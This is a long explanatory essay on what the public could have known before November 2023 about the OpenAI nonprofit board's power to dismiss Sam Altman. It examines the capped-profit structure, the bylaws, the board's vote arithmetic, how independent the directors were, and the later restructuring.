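# What the public knew before November 2023 about the OpenAI board's power to remove its chief executive

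## OpenAI, its board and its chief executive before the firing

In 2023 a charity controlled OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The charity's legal name was OpenAI, Inc., though OpenAI had taken to calling it "OpenAI Nonprofit". Its six directors had final authority over the whole organisation, including the choice of chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days it had agreed to take him back.

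The board's power to fire Altman was no secret. OpenAI had published the outline of the arrangement in 2019, and Altman had told a conference audience five months before his dismissal that the board could fire him. Yet according to Fortune (2024), he was "just as shocked as everyone else" when it happened. Documents and dates can show how much an outsider could have worked out beforehand, but interpreting them requires some idea of what OpenAI was and how a charity's board differs from a company's.

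### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI began as a charity with no for-profit arm. On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit research company that aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever was research director and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. Donors including Musk, Altman, Brockman and Amazon's cloud business committed a total of $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

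That expectation had changed by March 2019. The researchers had found that the most dramatic results came from systems with the most computing power, and OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Gifts would not cover that much. Altman later told the journalist Kara Swisher that OpenAI had looked for a way to raise such sums as a nonprofit, and had also tried the government, but found nobody willing (*Sam Altman on What Makes Him ‘Super Nervous’ About AI*, New York magazine's Intelligencer, 2023).

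OpenAI set up a company under its charity, OpenAI Nonprofit. The company was first called OpenAI LP and later OpenAI Global, LLC, and the charity's board controlled it. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to an agreed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above this profit cap went to the charity. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so a stake of $10 million could pay out at most $1 billion.

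In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman explained why OpenAI kept the charity in control by recalling a remark from the time, that too little would happen as a nonprofit and too much as a for-profit. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by the legal scholars Fan and Nguyen, gives worries about AI safety as the stated rationale for pairing a charity with a company. The two accounts are broadly consistent. OpenAI added a company because it needed money, and kept it under the charity's control because of its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

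After the change of 2019, the directors, who had previously governed a laboratory funded by donations, governed a business in which outsiders had invested and staff had a financial stake. Neither group could vote on who the directors were. As the business grew, so did the number of people who stood to lose from a board decision in which they had no formal say.

OpenAI grew very fast after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. By June 2023 investors valued it at more than $27 billion, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Miami Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ‘most important step yet’*. Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee in May and met President Biden in June. He also signed a public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

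Altman's remarks about his own industry gave people reason to ask who could stop him. Musk, who had left the board in February 2018, was already raising a similar question by charging that Microsoft effectively controlled OpenAI, which Altman denied. After the dismissal, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought that little had been at stake in the board's disputes until ChatGPT came out, and that OpenAI had until then been a research outfit with some interesting results. That seems right, and it helps explain why an arrangement that OpenAI had described in 2019 got so little outside scrutiny for the next four years.

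### Directors, officers and whom they answer to

A board of directors is the small group that holds final legal authority over a corporation. It acts by voting, and a single director has no authority to give the staff orders. In most corporations, the board's most important job is to choose the chief executive, monitor their performance, and find a replacement if necessary. The chief executive is an officer, someone the board appoints to run the organisation from day to day. Officers can have great influence and often know far more about the business than the directors do, but the board can remove them at any time.

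Three of OpenAI's directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were also employees of the organisation that the board oversaw. The two roles were separate, and the dismissal notice dealt with each. In *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, OpenAI (2023) stated that Altman would leave both his post as chief executive and his seat on the board. Brockman would step down as chairman of the board but stay in his job, reporting to the chief executive. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive without a seat on the board.

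In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. The directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for their benefit, which in practice gives directors strong reason to protect the value of the investment. Some founders hold super-voting shares, which carry extra votes. A founder with enough of them can replace any director who proposes to fire him, so the board has little real power over him.

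A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their fiduciary duty to its charitable purpose. In its Charter, the statement of principles it adopted in 2018, OpenAI wrote that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, which has no vote on who the directors are. Even Microsoft, an investor in the capped-profit company, had no board seat. *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023), published three days after the dismissal, explained that investors could not vote the directors out either.

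In June 2023, Altman counted this freedom from shareholders as an advantage. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*, Shin (2023) reports that he ruled out a stock-market listing for the time being because OpenAI might one day make decisions about superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) that investors in a listed company would find very strange. He sounded less pleased with the board's freedom in March 2024, after it had fired him. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* that, unless someone adds other rules, a nonprofit's board has a great deal of power and its members "don't really answer to anyone".

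He was overstating it slightly, because state attorneys general supervise charities. Not For Private Gain, which criticizes OpenAI's later restructuring, reminded the attorneys general of California and Delaware that they had authority over the board's decisions. But attorneys general step in when directors betray a charity's purpose or misuse its assets. Choosing the chief executive was up to the board, and no outsider had a vote.

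### The five days, and two kinds of power

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board announced that it had removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors remained: Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Brockman, who had lost his own seat, quit the same day. By Monday the board had replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft had offered Altman a job. More than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, had also signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time (already 22 November on the East Coast), OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for his return under a new board, as PBS reported. D'Angelo was the only director to keep a seat. On 29 November Altman and the new chair, Bret Taylor, told the staff that Altman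 was coming back as chief executive.

The board had the power to fire Altman, since it did fire him, but it would be odd to say that it had all the power it needed. The word "power" has two meanings here.

Legal removal power is the board's right, under the law and its bylaws, to dismiss the chief executive by vote. Effective removal power is its ability to make that dismissal last without wrecking the organisation.

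OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove its chief executive, but this did not guarantee that it could make the removal last. Employees could leave with him, businesses that had offered favourable terms because they trusted him could withdraw them, and a competitor could offer jobs to the entire staff. The board might then have to ask him to return, and he could set conditions. It may have assumed that its legal power was enough to keep him out.

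OpenAI's investors had no formal say in its governance, but Confino pointed out that they might still hold back future money, depending on the terms of their deals, and that Microsoft could withhold the computing power that OpenAI's technology ran on. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told him that the people who supplied the capital technically had little say in the governance but had a lot of influence because they supplied it. Similarly, a lender with no vote can sometimes push out a chief executive by refusing to renew a loan.

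Outsiders can learn more in advance about a board's legal power than about its effective power. Legal power rests on documents, so an outsider who obtained the right ones could in principle settle whether the board had it. Effective power depends on what employees, investors and business partners would do in a crisis, and they may not know themselves. In the summer of 2023, an outsider could have made an informed guess about it, based partly on public information, but no document would have settled the question.

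### What counts as public knowledge

In hindsight, remarks that had drawn little comment before November 2023 looked like warnings, and the failure of OpenAI's board structure seemed inevitable even to people who had never thought about it before. A source therefore counts as evidence of public understanding only if it was published before 17 November 2023. Later testimony can show whether an earlier statement was true, but not what people believed when they first heard it.

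The board's dismissal notice and Confino's article, which is useful on how the structure worked, both appeared just after the cut-off. Altman's comments at the World Economic Forum in Davos came two months after it, in January 2024. When reminded there that he had once said the board could fire him, he replied, "The board did that." This confirms that his earlier claim was legally correct, but it does not show how his listeners had understood it. The date of the claim had also become less clear. Fortune placed it in the spring of 2023, but the best-known version comes from the Bloomberg Technology Summit on 22 June, from which Robison (2023) reported the same day.

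Web pages need particular care because their owners rewrite them. OpenAI's *Our structure* now describes an arrangement that dates from October 2025, and OpenAI says there that the nonprofit has "always" governed and controlled the for-profit. That recent claim about the past is useful evidence only because OpenAI had written in March 2019 that the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Interviews count from the day they reached the public, whatever the date on a written transcript. Altman's first long conversation with Fridman therefore counts from 25 March 2023, when Lex Fridman Podcast's *#367* (2023) came out, and his conversation with Swisher from 23 March, the Thursday Prakash (2023) gave for it.

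The rule covers what a diligent outsider could have found, which is much more than most people who used ChatGPT in 2023 looked for. It includes the contents of private contracts only where OpenAI or a reporter had disclosed them.

These are the main statements that pass the test:

- 11 December 2015: OpenAI announces itself as a nonprofit with no shareholders to serve.
- April 2018: OpenAI, in its Charter, declares that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity.
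- 11 March 2019: OpenAI presents the capped-profit company and states that OpenAI Nonprofit's board controls it.
- 23 March 2023: Altman tells Swisher, in the interview that Intelligencer printed, that the nonprofit "controls us" and that Microsoft has no board seat.
- 25 March 2023: Altman tells Fridman, in the conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, that the nonprofit is "still fully in charge" and that he does not want control of the board.
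- 6 June 2023: Altman rules out a stock-market listing for now, as Shin reports, because investors might object to OpenAI's decisions.
- 22 June 2023: Altman says on stage at the Bloomberg summit, in words that appear in Fast Company's *Sam Altman*, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

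## What OpenAI published about nonprofit control

Most of what an outsider could learn about the board's authority came from one post, *OpenAI LP*, which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, both directors, published on OpenAI's website on 11 March 2019. It explained why a nonprofit was about to take investors' money. Only a few of its sentences deal with control, and OpenAI was still repeating most of them in autumn 2023.

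### The 2019 post, clause by clause

OpenAI wrote that "the company is controlled by OpenAI Nonprofit's board" and attached no conditions, such as decisions that investors could veto or a date on which the control would lapse. The same day, on the web forum Hacker News, Brockman answered a question about why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. He replied that OpenAI had needed to write its own rules, including "Full control to OpenAI Nonprofit". His answer appears in a footnote to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which former employees, law professors and others opposed a later plan to end that control.

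Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that OpenAI's obligation to its Charter came before returns, even if they lost their whole stake. A notice at the top of the investor paperwork warned of this. At least one promise in the Charter could have led to such a loss. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before it did. Brockman and Sutskever added in the post that OpenAI would merge with such an organisation even if investors got reduced payouts or none.

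Two further clauses covered directors' financial stakes in the company. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at any one time, which meant at most three of the eight in March 2019 and two of the six in 2023. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. OpenAI gave the example of payouts to investors and employees, but did not explain who would decide whether a conflict existed or whether choosing a chief executive could count as one.

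Brockman and Sutskever hoped that the arrangement would work until OpenAI had completed its mission, but they warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". They described the commitment to the mission itself as legal and personal. The post therefore committed OpenAI to its mission but left it room to change its structure, including the nonprofit's control, so it did not promise that the board would always be in charge.

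### Who owned the company and who ran it

The post did not explain how a charity's board could control a company in which other people had put most of the money. It could do so because ownership and management ran along separate lines. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, traced both. With the name that the lowest company had by 2023, the chain runs as follows:

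- OpenAI Nonprofit, the charity with the board, owned and controlled a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC.
- OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of OpenAI LP and also the manager of the company beneath it.
- OpenAI LP, in which employees and investors held their capped stakes, owned most of that lower company.
- The lower company, OpenAI Global, LLC, had Microsoft as its minority owner.

"GP" stands for general partner. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, while the limited partners contribute money and stay out of management. A limited liability company can work similarly if its operating agreement puts a manager in charge. The board had control through OpenAI GP LLC because the directors governed the charity, the charity wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, and OpenAI GP LLC had the right to manage everything below it.

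The charity's control did not depend on owning much of the business. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), relying on reporting from 2023, put the charity's stake at about 2% of the equity, plus the right to all profits above the caps. Microsoft or a venture fund could buy a larger share of the profits without gaining any control over the company.

Even people close to OpenAI blurred the distinction between ownership and control. In November 2023 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a panel that OpenAI "is owned by a non-profit", when it was actually controlled by one, and suggested that this made it more trustworthy than Meta.

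The names of OpenAI's entities changed often enough to make its structure hard to follow. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* places a holding company where Aprill and her co-authors have OpenAI LP, and the notes to a diagram in KidzSearch's *OpenAI corporate structure.svg* record that OpenAI LP became OpenAI OpCo, LLC in January 2023. In 2019 OpenAI had simplified its description of the structure by calling the charity itself the general partner. The accounts agree that the right to manage the business led back to the charity's board.

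### The profit cap

The profit cap determined how returns were divided but gave no one voting rights. Each investor could receive up to a fixed multiple of their investment, negotiated with OpenAI in advance, and anything above that went to OpenAI Nonprofit. For first-round investors the multiple was 100, so a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion. If that stake would have been worth $5 billion without the cap, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $4 billion. If it would have been worth $600 million, the investor would keep all of it.

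A first-round stake thus had to grow a hundredfold before the charity received any money under the cap. OpenAI thought this could happen because, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. It also expected lower multiples in later rounds, but outsiders could calculate the threshold only for the first. As late as November 2025, Not for Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its current caps.

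OpenAI explained its cap on returns in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023. Without the cap, OpenAI said, it might have an incentive to capture value "without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Altman had told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2021 that an incentive for unlimited profit had made OpenAI's leaders very nervous.

After the firing, The Economist reported in *Non-profit motives* that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compound, the multiple of 100 roughly doubles after four years of increases. After five, it is about 249, and the investor and the charity split the $5 billion stake almost evenly. After nine, it is about 516, and the investor takes the whole $5 billion. The charity then gets nothing, instead of the $4 billion it would receive under the original cap, even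 though the cap still formally exists. The rising cap would also have given patient investors a growing reason to want more profit, the incentive that OpenAI had said it wanted to limit. The Economist added that OpenAI could reinvest its profits until it reached AGI, so investors might wait a long time for any payout.

### What OpenAI added in 2023

*Planning for AGI and beyond* is mostly about releasing AI models gradually, and it discusses the nonprofit in a single sentence. OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit "can override any for-profit interests", for example by letting OpenAI cancel its equity obligations to shareholders if safety required it, or sponsor a vast experiment in universal basic income. This went further than anything in the 2019 post, where OpenAI had warned investors that their stakes might suffer but had not named a specific thing it could do to them. OpenAI did not identify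 the contract term that allowed it to cancel the obligations.

Three months later Altman described the structure to the Senate in written testimony, which Not for Private Gain quotes at length. He said that the principal entity was a public charity and that the for-profit operations sat under a subsidiary the charity "fully controlled". By his account, each director had to act to further the mission, with humanity rather than investors as the main beneficiary. Most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity. Binding legal commitments capped the profits of investors and employees, and the charity kept the rest. He also told the senators that the charity alone would govern AGI technologies.

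In June 2023 OpenAI published a page called "Our structure". It has since replaced the text, but two news reports quoted passages from it before the firing: a VentureBeat article, which survives as a repost in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), and Gizmodo's *'Magic Intelligence in the Sky'*. These passages closely match Altman's testimony.

Fan and Nguyen quote much more of the page, including OpenAI's remark that its structure was "designed to be adaptable" and that this was "a feature, not a bug". But they quote a version from after the firing, since it mentions Microsoft's observer seat on the board, which Microsoft obtained only after Altman returned. Where their text matches the testimony or the two news reports, it is good evidence of what the public could read in June. The remark about adaptability may also have been on the page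 then, but their article isn't enough to confirm it.

On the June page, OpenAI wrote that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology. A board of six could therefore cut off Microsoft, the company's largest investor, from OpenAI's most valuable product by deciding that the product was AGI.

The definition gave the directors wide discretion because OpenAI did not explain how anyone would measure whether a system outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. In February it had written that the first AGI would be only a point along a continuum, so the board would have to choose which point counted. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so operational, but that he saw no legal obstacle. He did foresee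 a "big dispute" with Microsoft if OpenAI was sincere about its mission. The nonprofit did not own the company outright, so Microsoft could object as a minority owner.

The page had been online for more than four months before the press covered it. Logan Kilpatrick, an OpenAI employee who worked with outside developers, quoted it on X in reply to Brad Smith's remark about ownership, and VentureBeat reported on his thread days before the board dismissed Altman. Fortune (2024) was still quoting the clause the following July.

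### Control of the company, of investors and of the chief executive

Readers could easily take "fully controlled" to mean that the nonprofit could govern the subsidiary, override its investors and dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI had published more about some of these powers than about others.

OpenAI stated outright in 2019 that its board had the power to govern the subsidiary, and repeated this in the testimony and on the June page. A spokesperson told VentureBeat in November 2023 that "our board governs the company".

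OpenAI disclosed in stages that it had the power to override investors. In 2019 it wrote that the Charter came before their returns, and in February 2023 that the nonprofit could override for-profit interests altogether. The right to declare AGI was also a power over investors, because its main commercial effect would have been on Microsoft. Outsiders did not have the full text of the contracts, so they knew that OpenAI claimed this power but could not judge how well it would hold up if an investor sued.

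None of these documents states that the board could dismiss the chief executive. The 2019 post mentions the position once, in brackets after Altman's name in a list of directors. *Planning for AGI and beyond* does not mention the position, and none of the five provisions in the testimony concerns hiring or firing. An outsider had to infer the power from OpenAI's structure. In 2019 OpenAI listed Altman as an employee of the capped-profit company, which the charity's board controlled, and whoever manages a company can normally replace its officers.

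That last step came from general business law, not from anything OpenAI had written, and contracts can change the default rules. An operating agreement could have given investors a veto over a change of chief executive, or Altman's own contract could have protected him. Nothing public suggested either, and "full control" would have been an odd description of a board that could not choose who ran the company. The inference was strong, but it remained an inference until Altman confirmed it on stage in June 2023.

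Distinguishing these powers also matters because a board can use one without the others. Directors could cancel payouts to investors and keep the chief executive, or, as they did in November 2023, dismiss the chief executive and leave every investor's contract unchanged. OpenAI's most dramatic published language, about cancelling equity and overriding profit, had prepared readers for a clash with investors over safety much more than for an ordinary personnel decision by a board that answered to no shareholders.

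### What became of the commitments

OpenAI has since used the freedom it reserved in 2019. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the charity held shares and funded work in health care, education and science. After pressure on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, OpenAI reversed the part about control in May 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the charity's board would keep control of the new corporation. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, when the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors, can replace them at any time, and holds a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that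 the profit caps are gone. An independent panel must now verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI has extended Microsoft's rights through 2032 to include models built after such a declaration. Not for Private Gain regards the Foundation's control as a significant downgrade from the old right to manage the company directly, partly because two-thirds of the shareholders can now remove directors too, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation kept a safety committee that can halt the release of a model, and Not for Private Gain (2026) cites testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it has delayed releases.

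## The legal power to dismiss: rules, votes and independence

Until June 2023, readers of OpenAI's own publications had to infer that the board could dismiss the chief executive. But OpenAI's bylaws, on file with California's attorney general since August 2017, explicitly gave the board the right to remove any officer. Outsiders could also use them to work out how many votes a dismissal would take. That number began to matter in the summer of 2023, because the directors who did not work for OpenAI could no longer outvote the three who did.

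### The rules on paper

OpenAI Nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware Code's *Board of directors*, the board runs the corporation or directs the people who do. It decides by a majority of the directors present at a meeting, if a quorum attends, normally a majority of the whole board. These rules also apply to a charity unless its certificate of incorporation changes them. Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2012) adapts much of the remaining law to corporations without shares by substituting "members" for shareholders. Each corporation's bylaws or board mostly determine how its officers are chosen and for how long, so anyone who wanted to know how OpenAI could dismiss its chief executive needed the bylaws.

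They took effect on 4 January 2016, and a copy forms part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which California's charity registry received on 28 August 2017. Four of the rules matter here:

- Officers "serve at the pleasure of the Board", which can remove them with or without cause, subject to any rights in an employment contract.
- The directors are also the corporation's only members, so they hold the votes that shareholders would have in a company. The members can remove any director at any time, with or without cause.
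- The president or any two directors can call a special meeting, but every director must have at least 48 hours' notice by phone or electronic message.
- The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. The members can act without a meeting or any notice if a majority of them signs.

The same people served as directors and as members, but the two bodies had different rules for written consent. The board's consent had to be unanimous, so while Altman was a director, the board could not have dismissed him as chief executive in writing without his signature. The members could remove him as a director without it. Four of the six could therefore have signed a paper removing Altman and Brockman from the board, which would also have ended their membership at once. Those four, now the entire board, could then have unanimously signed a second paper dismissing Altman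 as chief executive. Delaware Code (2017) did not require them to tell Altman in advance, only to promptly notify the members who had not signed.

It is uncertain whether the directors acted by written consent in November 2023. Fan and Nguyen record that Brockman was not part of the meeting on Altman's removal. His absence is hard to reconcile with 48 hours' notice to every director, but written consent would explain it.

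An outsider could almost certainly have obtained the bylaws before then. California keeps its charity registry open to the public, and people did ask states for OpenAI's paperwork. In December 2022, someone used MuckRock (2022), a public-records request service, to ask Vermont's attorney general for OpenAI's latest tax return.

The outsider would still have had reason for caution, because the text was old. It capped the board at seven directors, and OpenAI had eight by March 2019, so the directors had presumably amended it at least once. Under the certificate of incorporation in the same file, the corporation would have no members, but the bylaws made every director a member. A lawyer could have used that conflict to dispute the removal of a director by written consent, though not the board's right to dismiss an officer.

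A larger gap was that the bylaws covered officers of the charity, while the job that mattered in 2023 was chief executive of the whole organisation, including the capped-profit company. In 2017 the charity's president was Christopher Clark, its first chief operating officer, and Altman was listed only as a director. An outsider needed the bylaws to learn the directors' voting rules and OpenAI's 2019 post to learn that their votes also governed the capped-profit company.

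Before OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025, removing the chief executive required a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to an analysis by David Schizer reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Schizer, a Columbia law professor, was an expert witness for Musk in his suit against Altman, but on this point his account matches the 2016 bylaws.

### Counting the votes

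Each director had one vote, and the bylaws did not bar directors from voting on their own removal. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were the employee directors throughout, so the balance of votes depended on how many other directors there were.

| Date | Directors | Employee directors | Other directors | Majority needed | Could the others dismiss Altman alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Yes, if all five agreed |
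| Early 2023 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Yes, with one vote to spare |
| June 2023 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes, if all four agreed |
| From July 2023 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | No, they needed an employee director |

OpenAI listed the five others for March 2019 as D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman; Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; McCauley; and Shivon Zilis of Musk's company Neuralink. Even this list is not quite certain. The day after the dismissal, Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* pieced together the membership from archived web pages and tax filings. OpenAI's homepage on the day of the 2019 post still listed Sue Yoon instead of Zilis, as did its tax return for that year. Either way, the board had eight members, five of them from outside the staff.

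By early 2023, Karnofsky had left the board, and Toner and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had joined. Three of the six outside directors then left within about six months.

Hoffman announced in early March that he was leaving the board. Malay Mail (2023) reported on 4 March that he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest because his venture firm, Greylock, was backing companies that paid for OpenAI's tools. Loeber checked his LinkedIn profile, which lists the departure in January. The public had heard only that Hoffman was leaving by choice until two days after Altman's dismissal, when Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) reported that Altman had asked him to go and had been adamant about it.

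After Hoffman left, the board had eight directors, and the five outsiders could still dismiss Altman if they were unanimous. Zilis resigned on 23 March, according to Loeber, leaving four outsiders on a board of seven. Four votes were now enough to dismiss Altman, so the outsiders could still do it without any other director's support.

Hurd's departure ended that, and its date is less certain. He launched a presidential campaign on 22 June, as *Former CIA officer Will Hurd launches Republican presidential campaign* (Weissert, 2023) reported that morning. OpenAI's certificate barred the charity from intervening in political campaigns, so he had an obvious reason to leave. The Hill's *Hurd says he was freaked out by briefing while on OpenAI board* places his resignation in June, while Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) reported it on 13 July,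 so he had certainly left by then. On the day Hurd entered the race, Altman told the Bloomberg audience that the board could fire him. The outside directors could do so by themselves for at most three more weeks.

From then on, the board had three outsiders and three employees, and a tied vote would have left Altman in his job. The board decided by a majority of those present, so the outsiders needed either an employee's vote or an employee's absence. If one or two employees had missed a properly called meeting, the three outsiders would have been a majority of those present and could have dismissed Altman as chief executive, whether or not he was there. If all three employees had stayed away, the meeting would have lacked the quorum of four. Removing Altman from the board required a majority of all the directors, or four of the six, however many attended. In the end, Sutskever supplied the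 fourth vote.

The departures also made the outside directors easier to remove. In early 2023 the three employees on the board would have needed the votes of two outside directors to remove another, but from that spring onward they needed only one.

According to Shopifreaks, dismissing the chief executive has required the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors since October 2025. Whether this makes Altman harder to fire, as Shopifreaks put it in its headline, depends on the size and make-up of the board. Under the new rule, the November 2023 board would have needed the votes of two of its three non-employee directors, and Sutskever's vote would not have counted. A board with nine non-employee directors would need six votes.

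### What "independent" could mean

In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that most of OpenAI's directors were independent and that the independent ones held no equity. Whether most were independent depends on the definition. An independent director could be one with no equity in OpenAI, no job there, or no ties to businesses that compete or deal with it.

OpenAI's board looked most independent when judged on equity, and Altman was the best-known example. In *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, Robison (2023) reported from the Bloomberg summit that he had no stake in the company apart from an "immaterial" interest through Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he used to run. Altman told the audience that he already had "enough money" and had wondered about taking a single share so that he would never have to answer the question about equity again. According to Robison,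 Altman had originally gone without a stake to keep a majority of the board independent.

This explanation makes sense given OpenAI's 2019 rule that only a minority of directors could hold stakes. Suppose that Brockman and Sutskever both held them, as employees generally could. Altman could then have taken the single share he joked about while the board had seven members, since three of seven is a minority. On the board of six, three holders would have been exactly half, so the rule would have barred him from taking the share unless OpenAI filled a seat or another director gave up a stake. With Altman holding no equity, five of the seven directors in June and four of the six from July would have had none, so by this measure the board kept its independent majority.

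Equity was a sensible test of independence for decisions about payouts to investors, but it is of little use for a vote on the chief executive, who has a job to lose even if he owns no shares. Altman told the summit that he got "a lot of selfish benefit" from his job, including impact and access to interesting conversations. Robison quotes Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, who had told The New York Times that Altman would do work that did not make him richer because he probably had enough money already and because "he likes power". The equity test counted Altman among the independent directors, so it did not measure independence on the question of whether he should go.

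Employment is the better test of independence for a vote to remove the chief executive, because Brockman and Sutskever would have been judging the person who ran the organisation they worked for. In June, only four of the seven directors had no job at OpenAI, a majority of one. From July, only three of the six had no job there. By this test, Altman's statement to the Senate was true when he made it but stopped being true within two months.

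OpenAI also had to report its number of independent directors to the tax authorities every year. The tax form does not count directors as independent if the organisation or an affiliate pays them as staff, or if they or their family have certain business dealings with it. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2020), which Clark signed in November 2021, reported eight voting directors, only four of them independent. Three of the other four were employees, so one outside director must also have failed the test. By these figures, the board had no independent majority at the end of 2020. The return was public well before the dismissal, and it is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that the board had always had an independent majority.

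The numbers were better in OpenAI's *Form 990* (2022), which listed six of nine directors as independent, matching the number who did not work there. Outsiders could not have used the return before Altman's dismissal. Loeber found no sign of it on 18 November 2023, and on 12 December *A peek inside the black box that is OpenAI’s finances* (2023) described its figures as recently published. The return disclosed pay for 2022: $73,546 for Altman, $113,727 for Brockman, $334,572 for Sutskever, and nothing for the three outsiders who would vote to dismiss Altman. If OpenAI was also right that its independent directors held no equity, those three had no direct financial stake in whether he stayed.

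Directors could also have had indirect interests, which makes the test of outside ties harder to apply. OpenAI had named Hoffman's charitable foundation as an investor in 2019, though any return would have gone to the foundation and not to him. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was working on similar technology, and Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board* noted that he sat on the board of Microsoft. A Microsoft director voting on who should run OpenAI, Microsoft's most important AI partner, would have owed a duty to both organizations. Hoffman counted as independent if the word meant having no job at OpenAI, and probably if it meant having no equity, but it is difficult to see how he could have counted under any definition that included outside ties.

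D'Angelo stayed on the board with an arguably more direct conflict. Quora had developed Poe, a chat platform that partly ran on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe, since Hoffman had left over a less direct conflict through his investments. The comparison is fair, and OpenAI seems to have applied its standard unevenly. It is less clear how the conflict would have affected D'Angelo's vote. He might have gained from disruption at OpenAI as a competitor, but as a customer he had good reason to want the company stable.

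On the strictest definition of independence, which excludes D'Angelo as well as the employees, OpenAI's board did not have an independent majority at any point in 2023. Before Hoffman left, at most four of the nine directors were independent, counting Zilis despite her ties to Musk, who had become a vocal critic of OpenAI. In June, three of the seven directors were independent (Hurd, McCauley and Toner), and from July, two of six.

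Loeber also questioned Toner and McCauley, because both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group he called highly ideological. A reader replied that it was not that simple. A shared outlook may help predict how two directors will vote, but it is different from having a job or a business at stake, because directors who agree about AI policy do not gain anything by dismissing a chief executive.

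### The empty seats

The press reported the departures in 2023 mostly as stories about the people leaving. Malay Mail and Gulf News covered Hoffman's investments. Benzinga's *Mother Of Musk Twins Resigns From OpenAI* treated Zilis's resignation as part of the quarrel between Musk and Altman, and described her as one of six directors when there had been eight. Bloomberg Law came closest to describing a pattern, noting in July that Hurd was the third director to leave that year.

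Anyone could have worked out from OpenAI's public list of directors that the three outsiders needed the vote of one of the three employees to reach the four required for a dismissal. None of these reports is known to include this calculation, and if anyone else published it before November, it drew little attention. Loeber recalled that when news of the dismissal broke, people in the technology industry were asking who was on the board. He wrote that changes in the board's membership had never been the biggest news about OpenAI, and so had not caused the concern that perhaps they should have.

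OpenAI did not fill the three seats before the dismissal. In 2018 it had added D'Angelo about two months after Musk left, so the delay was noticeably longer this time. One possible explanation is that the bylaws required a majority of the votes at a meeting to elect a new director. On a board split three against three, either group could block the other's candidates. On 18 November Loeber wondered whether the board had been deadlocked, and a reader's comment under his timeline cited later newspaper reports that it had. Before the dismissal, outsiders could see that the seats were empty and that a deadlock was possible, but not that the directors were deadlocked.

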